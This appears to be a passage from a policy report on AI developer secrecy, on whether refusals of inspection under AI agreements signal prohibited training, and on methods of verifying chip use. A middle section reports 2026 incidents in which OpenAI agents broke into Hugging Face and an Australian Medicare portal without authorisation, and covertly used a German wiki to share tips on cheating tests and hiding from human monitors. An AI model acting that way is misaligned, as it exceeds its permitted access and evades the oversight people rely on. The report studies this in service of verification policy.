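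Google said that revealing the sources of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in them. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, since authors and publishers have sued several of them for using copyrighted work. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A company may therefore be hiding unlawful conduct unrelated to a prohibited program. An investigator who found that it had deleted records of its training data would face the same difficulty as the court in the Myers case, where the suspect might have fled because of a different robbery.

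Commercial pressure also affects which test results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only four published results from risk tests at the time of release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while bad risk results could invite lawsuits. A missing risk report is therefore weak evidence that the results were alarming.

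AI developers are also secretive about costs. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, a figure that would help investors judge whether the spending was likely to pay off. Google called its total costs highly confidential.

### Model weights and protection against theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying its developer, and can try to remove its safety limits. Eight of the 13 companies in the index did not release the weights of their flagship models.

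Secrecy about weights is more common among the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of model ability, were closed, and the next four had open weights. Developers that publish weights can still withhold details of their training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full description of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires before it will call a model open source.

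Developers fear theft by foreign governments as well as by competitors, and safety researchers ask for more secrecy to prevent it. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND, an American research institute, advised developers to keep copies on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them.

People who want to check compliance with AI agreements share this concern. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper also from RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look only for methods of checking that can protect models, data and code from theft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise says an ideal scheme would keep both sides' most important secrets secure, and compares them to state secrets and the Coca-Cola formula. A developer that refused to give inspectors a copy of its weights would therefore be acting much as these researchers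 advise.

But the reasons for guarding weights don't apply to everything a developer might withhold. Knowing how much compute went into a model, or in general terms how a company protects its weights, would not give a thief the model. Eight of the 13 companies published a general account of how they protect their weights, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for silence on other subjects. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

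An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found much less openness. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their weights, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were doing so. Some of the difference arose because the index prompted companies to disclose new information. Companies very probably still withhold the details a thief would want, such as the layout of their networks, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

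### Unreleased models and internal use

Surveys of this kind cover only models that outsiders know about. The index covers one released model per company, and Epoch AI's list of notable models can include unreleased models only if their existence is public. Neither can show how many models companies keep completely secret.

The index covers plans and procedures. Nine companies published some kind of plan for future models or products, and seven described the stages of a release. Google, for example, said it may begin with internal tests, then give a model to trusted outsiders, and then offer it to a small share of its users. An outsider can learn from this that unreleased models normally exist, but not which ones Google has now or what they can do.

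Companies reveal even less about how they use models internally. One indicator is whether a company discloses how it divides computing power among the teams that build and release its model. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer disclosed this, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did not. None of the 100 indicators covers whether a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. This is a serious gap because a company could break a future rule on AI development without releasing anything.

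Companies sometimes announce a model but restrict who can use it. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox web browser. A criminal could use that ability to break into computers, so the limit had a plausible safety reason.

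OpenAI withheld access to a model but revealed that it existed and roughly how capable it was. A company that conceals even a model's existence may only be preparing a product launch or finishing its tests, both of which are routine in a fast-moving industry. Announced restrictions show that developers hold back capable models for ordinary reasons, but not how often they conceal one completely.

### Data-centre sites

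Large AI models need data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Companies planning these buildings often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid the officials to reveal certain information. Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that agreements around Fredericksburg, Virginia, often covered a project's size and its demand for energy and water. Some also covered the company's name. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025) describes other methods of concealment in Minnesota.

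Researchers and reporters have counted these agreements in several states.

- In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found at least one agreement in 25 of 31 localities, according to University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.
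- In Wisconsin, WPR reported agreements in four of seven major projects. Officials kept things secret in the other three as well. In one of them, they worked behind the scenes for months before announcing a $12 billion data centre.
- In Pennsylvania, Turner (2026), in *‘Out of the conversation’*, found agreements for four of nine projects in the governor's fast-track permit program. Officials in a fifth municipality stopped answering, so the true number may be higher.

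The Virginia figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it includes any locality that has signed at least one agreement, so places with several projects are more likely to be included. Other reports show who signs but do not give a rate. Spotlight PA (2026) found that a member of Pennsylvania's state cabinet had signed an NDA, and Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) counted at least 54 signed by elected officials in Louisiana.

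Companies and officials say they need the agreements to protect corporate secrets and negotiate freely. Critics say the secrecy gives companies an advantage when they shop among counties for the best deal. Both explanations are commercial, and neither suggests a hidden AI program.

The number of these agreements may overstate how secretive AI developers are. Many of the companies build data centres for others to use, and the data centres also host ordinary websites and business software. WPR notes that limited disclosure is fairly common for development proposals of any kind during planning.

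The secrecy is also usually temporary, because a finished data centre is hard to hide. Meta's complex in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, will be as big as 12 football fields. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, which would be impossible if most of them were secret. It is therefore normal for a company to conceal its plans during negotiations, but it would not be normal to conceal a large working data centre from the authorities.

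Public opposition may be changing these habits. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) described residents' complaints about secrecy in dozens of localities. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments, the first big technology company to do so, according to Bisnow.

### How the law protects secrecy

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and European law has a similar condition. A company that publishes a training method can no longer claim it as a trade secret, so lawyers may advise companies to stay silent even about information of modest value.

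Laws that require AI companies to disclose information usually also protect the companies' secrets. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and may ask only for what they strictly need. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little disclosure to the public. The main exception is a summary of the data used to train a model. A company can therefore give the regulator everything the law requires while telling the public almost nothing.

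California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, also permits redactions for trade secrets.

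Local governments can use exemptions in public records laws to withhold their agreements with developers. When a citizen of Orange County, Virginia, asked for its agreements with data-centre developers, the county at first withheld two of them. SWVA Today reports that the county relied on an exemption for proprietary information that a company supplies under a promise of confidentiality. Legislators in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have proposed banning confidentiality agreements in economic development projects. None of the bills had passed when the AI Now Institute, which supports a ban, described them.

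### American, Chinese and European developers

American companies scored somewhat higher than Chinese ones on the index as a whole. Even without IBM, the American average was 36.5, against 29 for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Leaving out Writer as well lowers the American average to about 31, so the difference depends largely on two companies that are not typical frontier developers.

Developers differ more in what they withhold than in how much. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their flagship models, and each met three of the four indicators on basic facts about the model. OpenAI, Google and xAI met none, and Anthropic met one. DeepSeek also disclosed more about its computing than any large American developer except IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more than the two Chinese companies about risks, safeguards and monitoring after release.

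Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the strongest models with published weights are overwhelmingly Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8. Outsiders can test these models directly, but they cannot tell from the weights which other models their developers have trained.

Chinese companies may also have less freedom to choose what to disclose. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported the same year that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. If these reports are right, a Chinese company that refused to let foreign inspectors interview its staff might be following an industry-wide state rule.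 But both reports relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside China has measured how widely such rules apply.

The evidence for any national comparison is thin. The index covers only two Chinese companies, and neither prepared its own report. Companies that prepared their own scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could add facts outsiders would not have found. The American researchers had a Chinese speaker on their team but acknowledge they may have missed information. They also say their questions may fit Western institutions better. A Chinese company might report to its government in ways the index does not count.

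American developers' secrecy makes it harder to compare countries. Stanford HAI finds that American models appear to use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American developers haven't reported their figures. The only European company in the index is Mistral, a French developer that scored 18, and one company is too few to support any claim about European developers in general.

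### What developers usually withhold

The table lists items from most to least commonly withheld. "Measured" means someone has counted companies, models or places. "Judged" means the rating is an estimate from indirect evidence, so the positions of those items are uncertain.

| Item | How commonly developers withhold it from the public | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and tests | 13 of 13 companies | Measured by Wan and colleagues |
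| Details of security that would help a thief | Almost always | Judged |
| Training code | 12 of 13 companies, and 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 | Measured by Wan and colleagues and Stanford HAI |
| Sources of licensed data | 12 of 13 companies | Measured by Wan and colleagues |
| Compute used in the final training run | 11 of 13 companies | Measured by Wan and colleagues |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Usually, at least in detail | Judged |
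| Existence and abilities of unreleased models | Often, until shortly before release | Judged |
| Data-centre plans before approval | NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities, 4 of 7 Wisconsin projects and at least 4 of 9 Pennsylvania projects | Measured, but not only for AI developers |
| Amount of training data | 8 of 13 companies | Measured by Wan and colleagues |
| Weights of the flagship model | 8 of 13 companies, and more often for the most capable models | Measured by Wan and colleagues and Mozilla |
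| General measures against theft of weights | 5 of 13 companies | Measured by Wan and colleagues |
| Who provides the computing power | 4 of 13 companies | Measured by Wan and colleagues |
| Location of a large working data centre | Seldom for long | Judged |

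## What a refusal by an AI developer would show

No international agreement limits the training of AI models yet, so proposals are the only guide to what a prohibited AI program would be. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect inspectors to look for two main violations: training runs that exceed an agreed limit, and data centres that break agreed rules on size or location.

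Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than people. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests banning any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. H100s are a common type of AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

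These limits would forbid work that developers now do openly. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, took about four times the proposed maximum. Companies could still run their existing models for customers, and the same chips can also train models, so a developer could break the ban with chips and staff it already had. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that outside measurements such as power use would probably not reliably distinguish training a model from running one if a government was trying to fool the inspectors.

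The proposal would also ban some research, and banned research is even harder to distinguish from permitted work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

### Refusing the weights and refusing a chip count

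How much a refusal shows depends on what inspectors ask for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have a prohibited program, so the prior is 10%. The refusal rates below are invented, because no inspectors have made such requests under an agreement.

Inspectors first ask each developer for a copy of its model weights. Guilty developers refuse 95% of the time, and innocent ones refuse 90% of the time because they too want to prevent theft. With 100 guilty developers and 900 innocent ones, that makes 95 guilty refusals and 810 innocent ones, so a refusal raises the chance that a developer is guilty only from 10% to 10.5%.

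Inspectors then ask to count the chips in each developer's data centres, under rules that keep its software and methods hidden. Of the guilty developers, 80% refuse, compared with 15% of the innocent ones. There are now 80 refusals from guilty developers and 135 from innocent ones, so a developer that refuses has about a 37% chance of being guilty.

| Request | Guilty developers refuse | Innocent developers refuse | Probability of guilt after refusal | Probability of guilt after agreement |
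|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| Protected chip count | 80% | 15% | 37% | 3% |
| Protected chip count, if the violation uses only declared chips | 20% | 15% | 13% | 9% |

The last row shows that the request has to fit the suspected violation. A count can expose chips that a developer failed to declare, but not what the declared chips were doing. A developer that used declared chips for a forbidden training run would therefore have little reason to refuse the count.

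The innocent refusal rate of 15% is probably the easiest number to dispute. A chip count needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting immediately. But a count would reveal how much computing power a company has, which most developers keep from competitors. If 40% of innocent developers refused for that reason, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt only to 18%.

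Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could presume a violation when a party does not cooperate, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation. At the rates in the first two rows, that presumption would be wrong for 63% of the developers that refused the count and almost 90% of those that refused to hand over their weights. Baker and colleagues also list milder responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation of the suspicious site. These seem better suited to developers that refused the count, whose probability of a violation is 37%.

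### What OpenAI was slow to disclose in 2026

Recent incidents at OpenAI show that a developer may withhold information for reasons unrelated to a banned program. In 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, repeatedly did things on the internet that it had not authorised, and it reported some of these incidents late. They were accidents during training and testing that no international agreement prohibited.

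In the best-known incident, in July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it disclosed that breach the day after it found out. It took much longer to reveal that other agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, as a message board for about two months. They exchanged tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks, but the company acknowledged it only on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*).

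In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had considered the wiki case similar to misbehaviour already described in its research publications, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

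Another agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. OpenAI learned of the access in August and had documented it internally by the 12th, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public.

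OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He apologised and said the company should have given notice even if it had only partial information.

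This explanation is plausible. OpenAI had found the breach while searching billions of agent runs. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, then took five days to confirm the weakness and at first rated its impact as low. But OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning before finishing its investigation, and it later reported a case in New South Wales within 48 hours. The company also had self-interested reasons to wait, since it was already facing criticism over Hugging Face and could expect questions about whether its agent had broken Australian law.

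None of those reasons requires a banned program. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An analyst who suspected from OpenAI's silence in August only that it knew of more accidents would have been right, but one who inferred a banned program would have gone wrong at the third step of the Myers analysis, which moves from having something to hide to hiding the thing suspected.

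These cases don't show how often developers withhold such information, because they concern one company and cover only information that eventually became public.

### Features that make a refusal more telling

It is useful to compare a refusal with the developer's own past practice, which already reflects how secretive the company is. If a company has allowed chip counts for three years and then stops, its general dislike of inspectors cannot explain the change, but a new owner, a recent theft or a new military contract might. These would probably affect many sites, so a refusal limited to one building is harder to explain innocently. OpenAI's silence about the wiki departed from its prompt disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, but that breach was a break-in at another company, whereas anyone could edit the wiki. OpenAI may have sincerely put the two events in different categories, though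 it may also have preferred the category that required less disclosure.

Comparison with other developers helps to show whether a change is unusual. If every developer stops publishing the size of its models in the same year, commercial pressure is a likely cause. A developer that refuses a chip count when all the others accept one deserves more attention, though it might still have an innocent reason, such as custom chips that its rivals would like to see. Developers with reassuring answers also have more reason to give them. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites like OpenAI's. When some companies give such answers, silence from the rest becomes more suspicious. That silence makes an unreported accident more likely, but it would be evidence of a banned program only if the question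 were about training limits.

Refusing an inspection that protects the developer's secrets is probably stronger evidence of a prohibited program than either kind of departure, because the protection removes the most common excuse, that inspectors would expose those secrets. The developer may still doubt that the protection works. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technical methods they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, so a company could reasonably object to an unfamiliar device attached to its chips. That objection is weaker if an inspector only counts the chips.

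Partial access can make a refusal harder to see. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine it, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the researchers a few days at its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. A company might set such limits to get a quick answer about one event, or to keep outsiders away from another. Nolan quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who pointed out that such groups depend on the company for future access, which could also make them reluctant to press for more.

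The timing of a refusal matters most when it follows a specific question. If inspectors ask about heavy power use at one data centre on certain nights and the developer then closes that site to them, that is more suspicious than a long-standing policy against visitors. But a pointed question can alarm an innocent company's lawyers, who may stop all voluntary answers. The questions from Ryan and Casar came when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, and a company in that position might decline to answer whatever the truth was.

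OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Different legal duties could explain the difference. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, while no American law required OpenAI to disclose this one. However, Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event, so the European duty may not have applied either.

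Destroying records can be the most incriminating conduct, but only if it breaks a normal routine. Companies delete users' conversations to protect privacy, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verification system might keep such data for only a few days. People also delete things to clean up. DseWiki's moderators destroyed evidence of what had happened when they began removing the agents' messages in June, but they were trying to repair their site. Cost is a poor excuse for deleting logs, because Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. A developer that erased its training logs ahead of schedule, just after inspectors had asked for them, would need a very good explanation. Even then, it might be hiding copyright infringement rather than a prohibited program.

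These features often occur together, so an analyst should not multiply the odds once for each. For example, a developer that stops cooperating after a specific question has also departed from its past practice.

### When a violator looks ordinary

Normal secrecy is not a sign of innocence either, though an analyst who has learned to discount it may treat it as one. In the earlier example, 95 of the 100 guilty developers refuse to hand over their weights, as do most innocent ones. A refusal is no reason for alarm, but a developer that refuses still has a 10.5% chance of being guilty. A developer with an illegal training run could also decline to publish its training compute without attracting notice, because most companies withhold it.

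Even methods of concealment that look unusual can be normal in this industry. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies as a way to hide purchases of AI hardware from financial investigators, but the Minnesota Star Tribune found companies using shell companies to plan ordinary data centres. A violator could copy the methods its competitors use for commercial reasons, and it would have more cover if they became more secretive.

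Inspectors need another way to find such a violator if refusals can't reveal it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis which found that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. This is only one study, and researchers have done little work on how well a determined builder could conceal such a facility. Smaller facilities may be detectable too, but nobody has established how small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites, which is more than 600 times lower than the size in that analysis. At about 10^15 operations a second for each chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass their separate limit on training compute in about 12 days.

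The 2026 incidents show how much discovery can depend on luck or on the developer. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that two researchers looking for signs of unauthorised agents found the wiki messages in late August. The site was public, and about half the account names seemed to refer to OpenAI. The Medicare breach left no such public trail, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. A forbidden training run inside a company's own data centre would touch no outside website, so outsiders would be even less likely to find it by chance.

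### States, companies and borrowed secrets

Companies and states need different baselines for refusal. Surveys of other companies give some idea of how much a company would normally withhold, but a state also has military and intelligence secrets. A defence ministry might turn foreign inspectors away from almost any computing site, whatever was running there, and nobody has measured how often this happens. An analyst who applied a company's refusal rate to a ministry would infer far too many violations.

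The prior probability of a prohibited program also differs between states and companies. Scher separates secret state projects, which may have hidden data centres and excellent security, from established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which inspectors already know about and which generally obey the law. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Criminal penalties would deter a project much less if the government had ordered it. A company's refusal might therefore be more surprising than a ministry's, but the prior probability that the company is running a prohibited program might also be lower.

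A refusal is harder to interpret when a state says it cannot open a data centre because doing so would expose a company's trade secrets. Suppose the company responds to requests for chip counts as before, refusing 80% of the time if the site holds a prohibited program and 15% of the time if it does not. Suppose also the government would independently block 20% of visits for other reasons. Inspectors who know only that someone refused should then put the probability of a program at about 23%, compared with 37% when the company alone decides.

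Inspectors can try to find out whether the company or the state is refusing. They can ask the company, though one that depends on its government may repeat what officials tell it to say. A better test is to offer inspections that keep the company's secrets hidden. If the company accepts and the state still refuses, trade secrets no longer explain the refusal. The state may have a legitimate secret of its own, such as military work on the same computers, but it should then have to say so openly and accept inspections limited to protect that secret. Brazil's dispute over its screened centrifuges ended when inspectors could check the plant without seeing the parts Brazil wanted to protect.

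A government also can't easily excuse a refusal by saying that the decision was the company's. Baker and colleagues assume that a government joining an agreement could constrain private companies in its territory. Some governments may lack that power under their current laws. That would be a good excuse if they had said so before signing, but a weak one if they first raised it after inspectors named a site.

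Cooperation by companies is weak evidence that the state has no separate project of its own. A government could open every commercial data centre in the country to inspectors while its army trained a forbidden model somewhere else. Before 1991, Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared nuclear sites while pursuing a secret weapons programme.

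## Rules and access methods that make a refusal informative

The rules partly determine how often innocent parties refuse inspections. Governments can make cooperation a duty and punish refusal, or they can offer inspections that let a party prove its compliance without revealing its other secrets. Both approaches can make a refusal stronger evidence of a prohibited program, but people easily confuse a penalty for refusing with a finding of guilt.

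### A duty to cooperate

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* made cooperation itself a duty for Iraq. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, and any failure to cooperate fully, would be "a further material breach" of its obligations. Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the inspections, had to report any interference immediately, and the Council would then meet to consider it.

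Because the paragraph joins the two failings with "and", a lawyer could argue that Iraq was in breach only if it committed both. The UN press release *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reads the paragraph more strictly, treating any false statement or omission as a breach by itself.

Inspectors can easily establish that they were refused entry, as they were in the 1992 standoff in Iraq. But they can't know that a declaration omits weapons without evidence that the weapons exist. When Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had none, officials who were already sure that it did took the declaration itself to be a breach.

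Most Council members treated a breach and the response to it as separate questions. The French ambassador welcomed the lack of "automaticity", meaning that a breach would not by itself authorise force. His Mexican colleague wanted credible inspections first and then a Council agreement on what to do. But the American ambassador, John Negroponte, also told the Council that every act of non-compliance would mean that Iraq had no intention of disarming, an inference that nothing in the resolution supports.

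The IAEA can similarly ask for a special inspection, under its standard agreement with a state, when the state's own information and routine inspections are not enough for it to do its job. North Korea refused one in 1993. The Washington Institute, an American research institute, argued that the agency should use this power at an impasse like the one it had reached in Syria. South Korea and Libya made a special inspection unnecessary by giving inspectors access to all the sites, people and information they asked for. A state has usually left a specific question unanswered by the time the agency asks for a special inspection, so refusing one is more informative than refusing a routine visit.

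If the question stays open, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report that the agency is unable to verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It can also find the state in non-compliance. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, treats "diversion" and "non-compliance" as separate terms (VCDNP 2022). The centre counted six cases of non-compliance by June 2022 and noted that the Board must report such cases to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can find non-compliance without showing that any uranium went into a bomb. A report that the agency cannot verify non-diversion is a weaker claim still, because the Council learns from it only what the inspectors do not know.

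### What courts presume about missing evidence

Courts have long held missing evidence against the party that withheld it. In Armory v Delamirie, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The judge told the jurors to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. The presumption settled how much the goldsmith had to pay without establishing the stones' actual quality.

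Modern American courts are more careful about drawing inferences from lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them. The committee that drafted the 2015 version reasoned that records lost through carelessness might have helped either side.

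Even this test would have failed for Iraq. Its leaders destroyed weapons and records in 1991 partly to keep inspectors from learning about them, so a court might well have found the necessary intent. The presumption that the records were embarrassing would have been correct, but anyone who used it to conclude that Iraq still had the weapons in 2002 would have been mistaken.

A duty to cooperate therefore justifies a penalty for refusing but does not establish that a program exists. It can still make refusals more informative, because it changes who refuses. Take the earlier case in which 80% of guilty AI developers and 40% of innocent ones refuse a chip count. With a prior of 10%, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 18%. Suppose a heavy fine cuts those refusal rates to 60% and 10%. The innocent rate falls further because innocent developers refuse only to protect commercial secrets,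 while guilty ones also want to avoid punishment for the violation. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt to 40%, so most of the developers fined would still be innocent. The fine also leads more guilty developers to let the inspectors in.

### Who should have to prove what

Defenders of strict rules reply that whoever holds the evidence should bear the burden of proof. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, explained that the 1991 cease-fire terms were designed this way. Iraq had to declare everything, and inspectors had only to check the declaration, not work out what forbidden weapons Iraq had left.

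The burden of proof reasonably falls on the inspected government. A government knows where its weapons went, whereas UNSCOM had a couple of hundred people to search Iraq. If the inspectors had to prove their case, the government would benefit from losing records.

The burden can also shift in practice while the rules stay the same. As sanctions hurt Iraqi civilians, Council members began to ask whether the unanswered questions still mattered and whether the inspectors might be wrong. According to Duelfer, the UN secretary-general weakened the inspectors further by mediating a dispute over access to sensitive sites in 1997 and 1998, because Iraq and UNSCOM then came before the Council as equals.

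But a burden of proof only decides who loses when evidence is missing. Iraq failed to meet its burden, although it had almost nothing left. Duelfer went beyond the rule when he wrote, before inspectors returned in 2002, that such weapons apparently had "fundamental importance to Baghdad" and that Iraq was suspected of continuing to develop them. He later led the Iraq Survey Group, whose findings did not support that suspicion.

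The burden is especially unfair when a party has to prove a negative. No government can show that its territory contains no anthrax, but it can show that it destroyed a particular batch if inspectors watched and counted. The arrangements annexed to Resolution 1441 barred Iraq from destroying prohibited items or records unless inspectors were present. If Iraq had followed such a rule in 1991, it could have proved most of what it later claimed.

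Rules can make the burden of proof fairer by requiring the inspected party to prove a limited claim, rather than the absence of any prohibited program, and by specifying in advance which records would support that claim. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts that nobody will prove complete compliance with limits on AI and would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond.

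Operators of AI chips can make a limited claim of this kind, because a known number of chips can do only so much work in a month. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 700,000 of them. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, the other 20,000 chip-hours allow at most about 7 × 10^22 operations. That is above the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run, but far below the 10^24 at which they would ban it. An operator that hid the same amount every month could reach the banned level in about 14 months. Inspectors would therefore have to track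 the unexplained hours over time, and also know that the operator had no other chips.

### Checking chips without exposing models

The second remedy is to reduce the burden of disclosure on innocent parties, so that fewer of them have a reason to stay silent. Chemical inspectors do this through managed access, but its methods, such as shrouds and restricted routes, are of limited use in a data centre. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Those tools have to show whether the computer is breaking a rule without showing what else it is doing.

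Some methods check only where the chips are. Inspectors can count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far it can be from each server. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

Other methods deal with what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the group to train a large model efficiently with other groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train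 models over slower connections.

Baker and colleagues describe devices that inspectors could attach to existing equipment. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips. Secured computers would check the copy against the declared work and repeat a sample of that work to test the operator's account. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much work the chips had done in total. Both sides would vet the devices beforehand, the owner for hidden transmitters and the inspectors for rigged meters.

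Some chips already support confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor while it runs code that both sides have approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this makes some checks possible now, at a limited scale, for calculations that are not very sensitive. It estimates that a large system able to protect the most sensitive work might take a few years of intense effort.

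| Method | What it could show | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips are at a site, and whether any leave | The technology exists, but inspectors need permission to enter |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | The chips' digital keys need better protection |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a model together | Probably feasible with small changes to existing equipment |
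| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Needs more research, testing and manufacturing |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether the operator's records are accurate | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Confidential computing | That approved code ran on the agreed data or model | Works at a limited scale for less sensitive tasks |
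| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Hidden sites or false records | Needs little new technology |

Progress on the more ambitious devices seems slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in March 2026, still called it a proposed design. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, so the methods that rely on people are the closest to ready.

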